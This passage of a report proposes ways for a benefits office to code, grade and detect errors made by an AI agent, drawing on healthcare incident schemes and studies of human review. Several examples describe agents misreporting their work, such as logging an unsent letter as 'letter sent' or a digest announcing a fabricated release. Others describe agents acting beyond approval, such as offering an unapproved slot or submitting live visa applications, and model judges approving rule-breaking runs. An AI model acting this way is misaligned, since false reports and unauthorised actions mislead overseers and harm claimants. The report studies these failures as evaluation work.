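- **Responsibility.** The failure is agentic if the agent could have avoided it, non-agentic if it came from outside conditions, and mixed if both contributed.
- **Failure type.** There are 65 of these in 16 families, such as tool misuse or an external tool failure.
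- **Workflow stage.** The stages are the model's training, understanding the goal, planning, carrying out the work, and composing the final response.
- **Agent capability.** The capabilities are perception, learning (which includes memory), reasoning, acting, self-regulation, and interaction with people or other agents.

The same symptom can receive different codes depending on its cause. Suppose a call to an outside service fails. If the agent invented one of the values it sent, the failure is agentic tool misuse. If the request was valid and the service was down, it is a non-agentic tool failure. If the service returned a garbled reply and the agent used it without checking, the failure is mixed.

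Whether the agent is responsible for a failure affects how it is repaired. The scheme's largest group is failures in acting while carrying out the work, and 61% of the GitHub cases in this group were non-agentic. Li and colleagues inspected 50 cases from the group and found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten non-agentic cases outside the agent and four of the seven agentic cases inside it. These numbers are very small, but an office that blames the model for every failed call will often try to repair the wrong thing.

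The researchers built the scheme from 397 failures described in research papers and extended it with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. They then stopped changing it and applied it to 69 failures from newer studies, of which 68 fitted an existing type. This is good coverage, although they judged the fit themselves.

The GitHub figures are a poor guide to clerical errors because they come from people who noticed that something had broken. External tool failures made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those in research papers. Misinterpretation of what the agent perceives, the category closest to misreading a digit on a form, made up 1.0% of the GitHub cases and 8.6% of those in papers. Programmers can report a service that is down because it produces an error message, which a wrong digit usually doesn't.

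MAST, an earlier scheme by Cemri and colleagues, covers systems in which several agents work together. According to Li and colleagues, it has 14 types of failure, including badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and faults in checking the work or deciding when to stop. When Li and colleagues matched their own scheme to MAST, 63% of their GitHub cases and 67% of their cases from papers fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. They acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. These are unnecessary for an office with a single agent but probably useful for one whose intake agent passes cases to a payments agent.

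### Why one list is not enough

Suppose a claimant never receives a letter about an appeal deadline. In WHO's lists, the error is that nobody sent the letter when it was due. In Li and colleagues' lists, the error could be that the agent forgot the last step, the letter service was down, or the plan left the letter out. Each of these needs a different repair, even though the service error is the same.

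A single fault can also produce different errors. An agent that does not retain what it read on page one may enter the wrong rent date in one case, leave out a child in the next and write to an old address in a third. An engineer would see one fault behind what look to the claimants like three unrelated mistakes.

If an office mixes both kinds of description in a single list, with "missing letter" next to "tool failure", many errors will fit two entries, and the totals will depend on which entry each coder chooses. With separate codes, the office can use the service code to find the claimants it must contact and the machine code to decide what to repair.

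Patient-safety researchers already classify incidents separately from the technical failures behind them. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, a case report about lost monitoring data in a heart intensive care unit, applies five frameworks independently to one account of the incident. The incident type, detection and harm are classified with WHO's framework, and the technical failure with another. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, a single researcher assigned WHO incident types, because this took less interpretation, and five researchers coded the rest, including the contributing factors. An office could divide the work in a similar way, with someone who knows the benefit rules coding the service error and someone who can read a log coding the technical failure.

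### Two errors that WHO's problems do not fit

WHO wrote its lists for human staff, so they need testing against errors that are typical of agents. One such error is a plausible but wrong value in the right record, such as a rent increase recorded as starting on 1 April when it started on 1 March. The agent performed the update in the right claimant's record, followed the right process and left no field blank. Of the five problems under clinical administration, only "incomplete or inadequate" could apply, and a coder could call any error inadequate. The documentation list does not cover the error either, because the entry is not missing, delayed, misfiled or unclear.

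WHO lists this sort of error among its problems for medicines, such as a wrong dose or a wrong quantity, but has no equivalent for an ordinary record. In the Japanese study, 15 of the 24 prescription errors concerned the name, dose, unit or schedule of a drug.

Patients find wrong content in their records too. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who could read their doctors' notes online. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of them considered it serious. The most common very serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, medical histories and medications. Even if half of these reports were wrong, a scheme without a code for wrong content would miss a large group of errors. The scheme therefore needs an extra problem, *wrong content*, for an entry that is in the right place but does not match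 the facts or the rules.

The other typical error is a step that the agent reports as done but never did. WHO's "not performed when indicated" covers the missing step but not the false report, which is a separate departure. A clerk will probably send a letter that the case notes list as still to go out, but if the notes record it as sent, nobody will look again and the omission becomes a silent failure. Advani found such false claims common in some simulated settings, so an office cannot assume that its own agent rarely makes them.

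WHO allows more than one incident type per incident, so a coder could record the missing letter and the false note as two errors. An agent that reports falsely would then appear to have skipped twice as many steps as it did. A yes-or-no field for false reports, like the one Akiyama and colleagues used for mistaken identity, avoids this double counting and still lets the office count the false reports.

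The classification also needs a code for lateness. WHO lists delay in getting hold of a document, but not delay in performing an administrative process. A decision letter sent three weeks late may leave the claimant too little time to appeal, and it needs a different fix from a letter that is never sent.

### A scheme in two parts

With these additions, the benefits office can describe each error in six fields, the first three about the service and the last three about the machine.

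| Field | Codes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Opening a claim; identifying the claimant; changing the record; calculating; paying; sending a letter; passing the case to staff | Form, record, letter, payment |
| Problem | Not done when due; late; incomplete; unavailable; wrong person; wrong process; wrong content | Form, record, letter, payment |
| False report | Yes; no | Case notes, compared with proof such as the letter service's list of items sent |
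| Responsibility | Agent; outside the agent; both; cannot tell | Agent log |
| Stage | Understanding; planning; carrying out; reporting; cannot tell | Agent log |
| Capability | Reading; memory; reasoning; acting; checking; communicating; cannot tell | Agent log |

"Wrong process" includes acting when the agent should have stopped. This would cover the visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted on the live government website, and an equipment order that an agent sends without a required document.

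The machine fields follow Li and colleagues with three changes. The office leaves out the training stage, which it cannot observe. It also leaves out the 65 failure types at first, because with only 50 errors, most types would have zero or one. Instead, the coder writes a sentence about the mechanism, and the office can turn recurring sentences into codes.

The last change is to add the code "cannot tell". Li and colleagues use "mixed" when the agent and outside conditions both contributed to an error, and also when the evidence does not point to one main source. An office should use "both" for the first case and "cannot tell" for the second. Many "both" codes would suggest that the agent and the systems around it work badly together, while many "cannot tell" codes would mean that the log does not store enough information.

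Coders also need a few rules:

1. Code the service fields before opening the log. A coder who has just read the agent's reasonable-sounding explanation may be less willing to call the result an error.
2. If one mistake causes others, code only the earliest departure. A wrong rent date leads to a wrong payment and a wrong letter, but it is one error.
3. Code a second error if it would have happened even without the first. If the agent gets the rent date wrong and also leaves out a child, the case has two.
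4. Ignore what the agent intended. WHO distinguishes errors, which are unintentional, from violations, which are deliberate. With an agent this would lead to long arguments about intention, and the claimant's payment is wrong either way.

The second rule departs from an option in WHO's framework, which lets each organisation decide which incident in a chain is the main one and suggests choosing the one nearest to the harm. In WHO's example, a patient who takes a blood thinner gets up at night and falls. If the patient is unhurt, the incident is classified as a fall. If staff find the same patient unconscious the next morning, the incident is probably classified as one of clinical management, with the fall as a contributing factor.

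Coding errors by outcome is awkward for an office that may not learn of the harm for a year, because it would have to recode the error when the complaint arrived. Li and colleagues prefer to code an error by the stage at which the fault entered, if there is evidence for it, and otherwise by the first sign of the fault. Their approach suits an audit better because it shows where repair is needed.

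### Three errors coded in full

The three errors below come from the invented benefits office. The details in the logs are invented too.

*The rent date.* A claimant reports a rent increase from 1 March, and the agent records 1 April. The process is changing the record, and the problem is wrong content. According to the case notes, the agent updated the rent, which is true, so there is no false report. In the log, the agent correctly quotes "1 March" when it reads the form but doesn't note the date anywhere, and 20 steps later it types "1 April". The agent is responsible, the stage is carrying out, and the capability that failed is memory.

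The same wrong date could receive other machine codes, even though the claimant's record would look the same. If the agent had quoted "1 April" when it first read the form, the capability would be coded as reading. If it had quoted the right date and then applied a backdating rule that did not cover this claimant, the capability would be coded as reasoning. If the log held only the final entry, the correct code would be "cannot tell".

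An agent recalculates a payment and asks the letter service to send the decision, but the service rejects the address because the postcode is missing. The agent closes the case and writes "letter sent" in the notes. We classify the process as "sending a letter" and the problem as "not done when due", and we mark "false report" as "yes" because the agent recorded the letter as sent.

The letter service correctly rejected an address without a postcode and returned an error to the agent, so the service was not at fault, though a coder might blame it. Li and colleagues treat ignoring a returned error signal as an agentic failure of self-regulation, so the codes are agent, carrying out and checking. If the service had accepted the address and then lost the letter, the service fields would stay the same, but the responsibility would lie outside the agent.

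A claimant reports a move, and the agent correctly enters the new address in the record. The letter software uses its own copy of the addresses, which it refreshes overnight, so the letter the agent then sends goes to the old address. The office's procedure requires the agent to check the preview of the letter against the record. The preview shows the old address, but the agent skips the check.

Two careful coders could easily disagree here. One might choose "wrong person" because the new tenant opened the letter, and the other "wrong content" because the letter was meant for the right claimant and only its address was wrong. A third might choose "not done when due" because the claimant received nothing.

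The office can settle this by defining "wrong person" as an error in which the agent works in another person's record or prepares something for another person. The agent did neither here, so the error is wrong content. As a result, the new tenant read about a stranger's income, a serious consequence that belongs in the harm grade.

The coders may also disagree about responsibility. The software supplied an outdated address, and the agent failed to check it. This closely resembles a case in Li and colleagues where the agent used a garbled reply without checking it, so the code is "both". Without the preview or the instruction to check it, the agent could not have known the address was outdated, and the code would be "outside the agent".

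| Field | Rent date | Unsent letter | Old address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Changing the record | Sending a letter | Sending a letter |
| Problem | Wrong content | Not done when due | Wrong content |
| False report | No | Yes | No |
| Responsibility | Agent | Agent | Both |
| Stage | Carrying out | Carrying out | Carrying out |
| Capability | Memory | Checking | Checking |

All three examples fall at the same stage, "carrying out." That may be due to the choice of examples, but 77% of Li and colleagues' GitHub cases also fell at this stage. If nearly all of the office's first hundred errors share one stage, the office can drop the stage field or divide "carrying out" into smaller steps.

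### Settling disagreements between coders

Some disagreement between annotators is normal with a new scheme. In Li and colleagues' early trials, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Most of the disagreement came from borderline cases and differing interpretations of the finer codes. The team rewrote the definitions and boundary rules, and a second annotator then coded a sample without seeing the earlier codes. Kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 on 150 GitHub failures and from 0.61 to 0.79 on 80 failures from papers, depending on the field. Different people coded different material in the two rounds, so the rewriting may not explain the whole improvement.

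The benefits office can follow a similar routine. Two people separately code the same 30 or so errors and compare their answers. Where they differ, they go back to the form or the log, because one of them has often missed something. If both saw the same evidence, the problem is the definition. A third person who knows the benefit rules then decides how to code the case, and the office adds the decision to the codebook with the case as an example. Someone then has to recode the earlier cases that the decision affects, or the figures for March and June will not be comparable.

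A fixed order of preference can prevent some of these disputes. *The patient safety practices of emergency medical teams in disaster zones* used one to classify statements, many of which did not fit WHO's classes neatly. In the benefits office, an agent that enters a claimant's rent increase in the record of someone with the same surname has changed the wrong person's record and failed to change the right one. If the codebook puts "wrong person" ahead of "not done when due", every coder will record this as a single "wrong person" error.

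Coders may also disagree about whether there was an error at all. Elder, Pallerla and Regan (2006), in *What do family physicians consider an error?*, sent doctors five scenarios, such as an abnormal test result that nobody followed up, and asked whether each contained an error. An office could write similar scenarios for its coders. One might describe a letter with the right amount but a misspelt name, and another an agent that skipped a required check but still paid the right amount. Skipping the check is an error under the definition used here, but a coder who looks only at the payment would miss it.

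A language model could act as one of the two coders. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 code all their records, and its agreement with the human annotator on the failure type was 0.72 for papers and 0.81 for GitHub. They also used a model to suggest labels, which may have raised those figures. DeepSeek-V3.1 coded written accounts of failures that someone had already found, so the result does not show that it could find the errors itself.

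The office should add new codes slowly. Li and colleagues added a type only when several records showed the same mechanism and no existing type covered it. If the office adds a code for every odd case, it will soon have a long list of codes, most with only one error each, and the 200 cases with handwritten dates will be scattered across the list.

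## Grading the harm of small errors

The coding scheme counts a misspelt name and a missed appeal deadline as one error each. The misspelling may annoy the claimant, but the missed deadline may cost them a year's income, so harm needs its own grade. Hospitals have such grades, but a benefits office that applied them as the Global Trigger Tool does would count almost nothing.

### The NCC MERP index

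The tool takes its grades from an index of medication errors by the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention in the United States (NCC MERP, 2022). The index sorts errors into nine categories by what happened to the patient.

| Category | What happened | In the Global Trigger Tool's count? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error, but none has occurred | No |
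| B | The error did not reach the patient | No |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | No |
| D | The error reached the patient, and someone had to monitor the patient to rule out harm or step in to prevent it | No |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Yes |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one | Yes |
| G | Permanent harm | Yes |
| H | The patient needed help to stay alive | Yes |
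| I | The patient died | Yes |

In the index, an omission always counts as an error that reached the patient, so failing to give a dose is at least category C. By the same reasoning, failing to send a letter that a claimant needed is an error that reached the claimant. The council's definition of harm covers emotional and psychological effects but not financial loss.

A later letter does not always mean worse harm. Griffin and Resar put a patient who stops breathing after a narcotic in category H, even if the patient needs a ventilator for only a few hours. That patient may recover fully, yet H comes after G, the category for permanent harm. An office should therefore not turn the letters into numbers and average them.

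### Why the Global Trigger Tool counts harm

Griffin and Resar argue that many errors injure nobody, while an injury is a clear outcome that doctors and managers take seriously. They also expect counting injuries to shift attention from who is to blame to how the system is designed. Reviewers judge harm from the patient's side by asking whether they themselves would be happy if the event happened to them.

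The tool includes harm that nobody could have prevented. What counts as preventable changes as medicine improves, so a measure limited to preventable harm could not show a trend.

The tool leaves out omissions because it measures the effects of care that staff actively gave. Reviewers who notice an omission can report it to others, but they do not count it in the rate.

### Why an office should not copy this

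The argument for a fixed definition applies equally to offices, but the other arguments are weaker there. An agent has no career to protect, so fear of blame affects only the staff who set it up and check it. An office also often does not see the outcome.

Clerical errors also rarely cause physical injury. The invented benefits office could make 500 errors in a month, cost claimants thousands of pounds, and have nothing to enter under E to I. Even if the definition of harm included money, the office would not count the misread date of birth until the child's supplement stopped, perhaps years later.

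Excluding omissions would do even more damage. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated office jobs using 566 checks, each specifying something the agent must do or must not do. Nine models working at their higher reasoning effort failed 12.5% of the "must do" checks and 25.1% of the "must not" checks. Because "must do" checks are far more common, they would account for about 55% of all failures. Some of those failures were actions done badly or late, so the share of pure omissions is lower, though probably not small.

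The figure is higher for medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Specialists had rated each possible action on a single scale that covered both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of omitting a right one, so the two kinds of error could be compared.

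They also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the main systems tested. A rule that ignored omissions would have given it a perfect record. A benefits office that used such a rule could improve its error figures by using an agent that closed every case without reading it.

### Three ways to count

An office could count every error, count only those that reached a person, or weight each error by the loss it is likely to cause.

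A count of every error is the best guide to what needs fixing, because the same fault can cause both harmless and serious mistakes. But the count doesn't measure how much the errors matter, so a month with 500 misspelt names looks the same as a month with 500 missed appeal deadlines. The count also rises when reviewers get better at finding errors, which a manager may mistake for the agent getting worse.

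Counting only the errors that reached someone reflects claimants' experience more closely, but it hides the work of whoever catches the rest. Suppose a clerk stops 200 wrong letters a month before they go out. The office sees a low count, decides the agent is reliable and moves the clerk to other work. The count then jumps, although the agent is no worse. This way of counting also misses the error in the child's date of birth until the supplement stops.

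The expected loss from an error is the chance that it leads to a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the supplement is worth £15 a week and will end a year early, and that half of the families affected will notice and get the money back. The expected loss is

0.5 × 52 × £15 = £390

which is about the same as 20 certain losses of £19. This weighting brings the date of birth to the top of the list, where it belongs. The weak point is the 0.5, which is a guess until the office has followed up some real cases, and nobody who sees only the £390 will know that. A total in pounds also leaves out harms that have no price. And if the office subtracts underpayments from overpayments, large errors in both directions can cancel out to zero.

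One benefit can have a higher rate of wrong claims than another but a lower rate of overpayment. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, reports that 7 in 100 State Pension claims were wrong, but overpayments were only 0.2% of spending. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, 4 in 100 claims were wrong and overpayments were 2.3% of spending. Across all benefits, most of the money overpaid was due to fraud or claimants' own mistakes, so these rates don't measure clerical accuracy.

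Definitions can matter even more than the choice of measure. The disability benefit's headline figure for overpayments, £660 million, excludes another £1,030 million that went to people whom DWP would not expect to know that they should report a change. DWP also reports errors of 10p a week or less separately from its headline share of wrong claims. An office could sensibly do the same, as long as it still reviews these errors, because a fault that changes thousands of payments by 10p may later change them by £10.

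The most useful arrangement for the benefits office is probably to count every error, mark whether it reached anyone, and estimate the loss in a separate column. The office can then calculate all three figures from the same reviews.

### Harm that is not an injury

Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), a team led from Cardiff University, faced a similar problem with family doctors, whose mistakes often cause delay or distress. In *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, they found 21 existing ways of grading harm in this setting, only six of which considered psychological harm. They wrote a new scale and refined it on samples of 100 incident reports, but had not yet tested whether different users would give the same grades.

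Their scale covers harm to a person's physical, mental or social functioning, and includes distress to relatives. It has no category for lost money. The last column below adds money, deadlines and privacy, as a proposal for the benefits office.

| Grade | Cardiff scale | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | The incident ran its course and harmed nobody | The rent date is wrong, but the claimant already receives the maximum |
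| No harm because someone acted | A chemist notices a wrong prescription | A clerk corrects the amount before payment |
| Mild | Effects that pass within hours, or brief distress | The office repays £19 before any bill falls due |
| Moderate | Effects that last for days, a short hospital stay, or longer anxiety | The claimant falls behind with the rent or spends weeks disputing a debt |
| Severe | Long-term or permanent effects | The claimant loses a home, or the right to appeal |
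| Death | The incident probably caused or hastened a death | The same |
| Insufficient detail | The report does not allow a grade | Nobody knows whether the claimant missed a deadline |

Cooper and colleagues grade a delay by its result, not its length. A decision letter that arrives three weeks late does no harm to someone who agrees with the decision, but severe harm to someone who loses an appeal because of it. If the full harm is unclear, the coder records the least severe harm that is evident rather than imagining how the patient must have felt. In one report, a dying patient went without drugs for three and a half hours while relatives struggled to get them. The researchers graded the relatives' distress as mild because the report mentioned no lasting effect, although they thought the experience must have been extremely upsetting.

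That rule keeps coders consistent, but in an audit the office's most dangerous errors could all receive the grade "no harm", because the sooner a reviewer finds an error, the less harm will be evident. The office should record two grades, one for the harm so far and one for the worst harm that could reasonably follow if nobody corrected the error.

The three errors coded earlier show the difference between harm so far and possible harm. The wrong rent date is mild on both grades for most claimants. The unsent letter is graded "insufficient detail" for harm so far, until someone asks the claimant, and "severe" for possible harm. The letter sent to an old address let the new tenant read about the claimant's income but has cost the claimant no money. Its possible harm depends on who lives there now. If the claimant moved out to escape a violent partner, the letter could be dangerous.

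Repayment cannot undo a disclosure like that, or a promise. In one of Barres and colleagues' simulated workdays, the best agent offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. The agent later wrote that no date was confirmed, but the advertiser had already received the offer.

Five language models later read runs like this one and judged, without seeing the checks, whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In 39% of the cases where a judge let a failed check pass, it had described the act that broke the rule and approved of it. An office that has a language model grade harm should therefore give it the written grades and the office's own rules, not just ask whether anything serious went wrong.

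### How errors pile up

A monthly error rate measures how fast mistakes arrive. The number of claimants with a wrong record also depends on how long each mistake stays there:

standing errors = errors per month × average months to correction

If the benefits office makes 500 errors a month and corrects them after eight months on average, it has 500 × 8 = 4,000 standing errors at any time. If it corrects them within a month, it has at most 500. An agent that made half as many errors would only bring the number down to 2,000 if corrections still took eight months.

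The formula assumes a steady state, but the number of standing errors is still rising in the agent's first months. An audit during that period will find fewer errors than a later one, even if the agent has not changed.

The average can also obscure how long some errors go undiscovered. Suppose that half of the errors are discovered after one month, because claimants complain, and the other half after 15 months. The average is still eight months, but 3,750 of the 4,000 standing errors are in the slower half. Handling complaints faster would barely change the total, so the office would have to search for the errors nobody complains about.

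Some errors cause a fixed loss, while others cost more the longer they go uncorrected. A rent increase recorded a month late costs one month's increase, however long the record stays wrong. A misread rent figure costs something every month until it is corrected. If every error of this second kind cost £20 a month, 4,000 of them would cost £80,000 a month and 500 would cost £10,000.

### Equal totals, unequal harm

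A loss of £10,000 could mean that 500 claimants each lost £20, or that ten each lost £1,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but they call for different responses. At ten minutes a case, correcting the records takes about 83 hours for the 500 claimants and less than two for the ten. The ten are likely to notice the error and may already be behind with their rent. Many of the 500 will never notice, though for a few of them £20 pays for a week's electricity. The office should report both the total loss and the number of people who lost more than a fixed sum, such as £100.

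Small losses can also fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose 200 of the 500 wrong cases involve handwritten dates, and handwritten forms make up 4,000 of the 50,000 cases. Then at least 5% of the handwritten cases are wrong, against about 0.7% of the rest, even though the overall rate is still 1%. If people who write by hand are more often old or disabled, the office is treating them worse without anyone deciding to. Something similar happened under human administration in the UK, where gaps in the records of people with caring responsibilities at home left some with too little State Pension.

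They can gather on one person as well. A claimant who reports changing wages on a handwritten form every month gives the agent 12 chances a year to make a mistake. At 5% each time, the chance of at least one error in the year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

and the chance of two or more is about 12%. This treats the errors as independent. If the agent keeps misreading the same person's handwriting, fewer people will have errors, but those who do will have many. Each case might look mild to a reviewer, so the office also needs a running total for each claimant.

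### Scoring possible failures

Engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis to rank failures in industries such as aerospace. A team lists how each step of a process could go wrong and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the failure that has the highest number.

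*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, June 2026) adapts the method to agents. It replaces detection with exposure, which covers how much of the system a failure affects and how long the effects last. Severity has four levels, adapted from a US military safety standard. People must review failures at the top two levels, catastrophic and critical. Marginal failures are sampled periodically, and software handles negligible ones.

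Boston and colleagues do not publish a scored example, so the one below is invented. It uses scores from 1 to 5.

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not send a decision letter | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Agent records a rent increase a month late | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

The tie means very little because the scores are ranks. They put failures in order without measuring the distance between them, so a severity of 4 is worse than 2 but not twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, show the problem with multiplying such scores. On ten-point scales, with severity as the first factor, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give 192. Raising the severity by one point in each increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

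A radiotherapy scale has the same problem. In the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), moving from rank 1 to rank 2 for either frequency or detection doubles the product of the ranks. That step doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01% to 0.02%, but multiplies the chance of missing the failure by twenty, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

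Using real quantities avoids this problem. Suppose the agent fails to send 20 letters a month, and one in ten of the affected claimants would have won an appeal worth £2,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × £2,000 = £4,000 a month. If the agent also records 100 rent increases late, at a cost of £19 each, the loss from those is £1,900. The letters now rank first. The number of months until an error is corrected can replace the detection score, since errors that are harder to detect last longer. For harms without a price, the office can use the severity levels and have a person check anything that could be severe, whatever the product.

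The list of failures should come from reviewed cases as well as from a meeting. Shebl and colleagues took the failures that two hospital teams had predicted for two antibiotics and compared them with 22 incidents that staff had reported. The teams had missed the types of failure behind nine of the incidents, seven of which were omitted doses. The sample is small and the reports were voluntary, but the result suggests that people find omissions hard to predict as well as to notice.

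Boston and colleagues tried their triage on an auditing system that read simulated company documents, using severity alone. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the rules sent 243 of them to people. This left people with much less to review, but 220 of the 243 came from hidden computer files that the simulator had counted as missing documents. A single defect, which made the system read every document as an invoice, caused 10,057 of the findings. The rules graded each of these as marginal and left them to automatic tracking, although Boston and colleagues conclude that defects of this kind should be repaired first. A benefits office that graded 200 misread dates one at a time could make the same mistake. It should group errors that share a cause and grade the fault by their combined harm.

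## Choosing how to look for errors

An office can code and grade only the errors it finds, and each method of looking finds different ones. Complaints may reveal mistakes that lower a claimant's payment, but probably not those that raise it. A program can compare 50,000 addresses overnight, but it cannot tell that a claimant forgot to mention a new job. The table compares five methods for the invented benefits office.

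| Method | Likely to find | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and staff reports | Losses that someone notices, even if the file looks correct | Overpayments, small losses, letters nobody expected | Little staff time, but the harm comes first |
| Human approval of each action | Obvious faults and odd amounts | Plausible values, misapplied rules, omissions | Staff time on every action |
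| Automatic checks on every case | Breaches of any rule a program can test | False facts that all the records agree on | Writing and maintaining the checks |
| Random audit | Errors of any kind, if reviewers look beyond the file | Most individual errors, because it covers few cases | Long reviews of mostly correct cases |
| Triggers followed by review | Errors that leave a known clue | Errors that leave no clue | Reviews of flagged cases, many of them correct |

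### People who see the result

Complaints can reveal errors that leave no trace in the office's files, because the claimant knows the actual rent. But they come only from people who notice a problem and think it worth reporting. Even in hospitals, staff report only 10 to 20% of errors. Complaint counts can also rise because the office has printed a phone number on its letters, so they are a poor measure of the agent's accuracy.

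Wu's 2026 study of a personal assistant in continuous use provides the most detailed evidence on how an agent's silent failures are discovered. The assistant runs on one Mac and sends its owner messages and daily digests. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses models from eight providers. Its safeguards include 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 checks on its rules and settings.

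Over eight weeks from April 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic indicators showed no problem. Wu sorted them by how the failure went unnoticed.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1 | Code that worked on the development machine failed on the Mac |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
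| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert only gave a generic web error |
| Fabrication | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| Skipped operational steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, the operating system was blocking a backup. It was also blocking some of the tools used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal.

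People caught roughly 70% of silent failures by looking at the output, often from vague clues such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. People notice that something is missing only if they expect it, and many claimants would not know that a decision letter was due.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the system's rule checks could have done. The checks that existed before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Some of the checks had never worked. For months, 67 of them ran an empty instruction and passed every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something and finding that a new check didn't flag it.

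The study covers one system, and its operator classified the failures with an AI collaborator that also helped write the incident reports and the paper. Nobody classified them independently. The unit tests scored close to zero partly by definition, because a failure they caught would not have counted as silent. The 70% is a share of the failures that someone eventually found, so it doesn't measure what share of all failures a reader would catch, and this reader was unusually attentive. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious failures, but it doesn't provide a detection rate that a benefits office could use.

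### Human approval of each action

Approval has one clear advantage over complaints: it can stop an error before it reaches anyone. Many organisations already have people check agents' work in some way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

The largest recent experiment on this kind of checking is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

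Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. They corrected 82% of misspelt or invented figures, such as ones with confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. In the benefits office, a wrong start date resembles the wrong-year errors, and a misapplied backdating rule resembles the errors that required understanding the rules.

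Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. When participants had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. An approval screen with a one-click "accept" and a long form for "reject" will probably have the same effect. People with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

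Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that speed, checking each of the benefits office's 50,000 monthly cases once would take about 670 hours, or the work of four or five full-time staff. Approving the record change, the payment and the letter separately could triple that. The office's approvers would know the rules better than the participants did, but they would be looking for one wrong case in 100 all day, instead of four in seven for a few minutes.

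Even experts can miss most errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, which is discouraging for an office whose typical error is £19. If the office's approvers wrongly objected at the same rate, they would send back almost 5,000 correct cases a month.

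*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and the teachers could see which answers were right. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

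When the mark was too low, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose marks an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI system had. The gap was larger in a regression estimate, at 0.30 points or 22%. When the mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. Approvers might similarly be more willing to let an agent's underpayment stand than a colleague's. Each teacher marked only one piece of work, so the experiment could not test the effect of fatigue.

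Experiments with agents are smaller but have found similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with an agent that sometimes planted a defect. They readily noticed a defect when it made a test fail, but when the tests passed, they often missed it while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed it.

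Better displays may not help people detect errors more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the usual log, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

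Approvers can also stop looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action without an approval prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Human review works well in some settings. According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and a clinician who was at the consultation can compare the note with what the patient said. An approver in a benefits office cannot make that comparison because they have never met the claimant.

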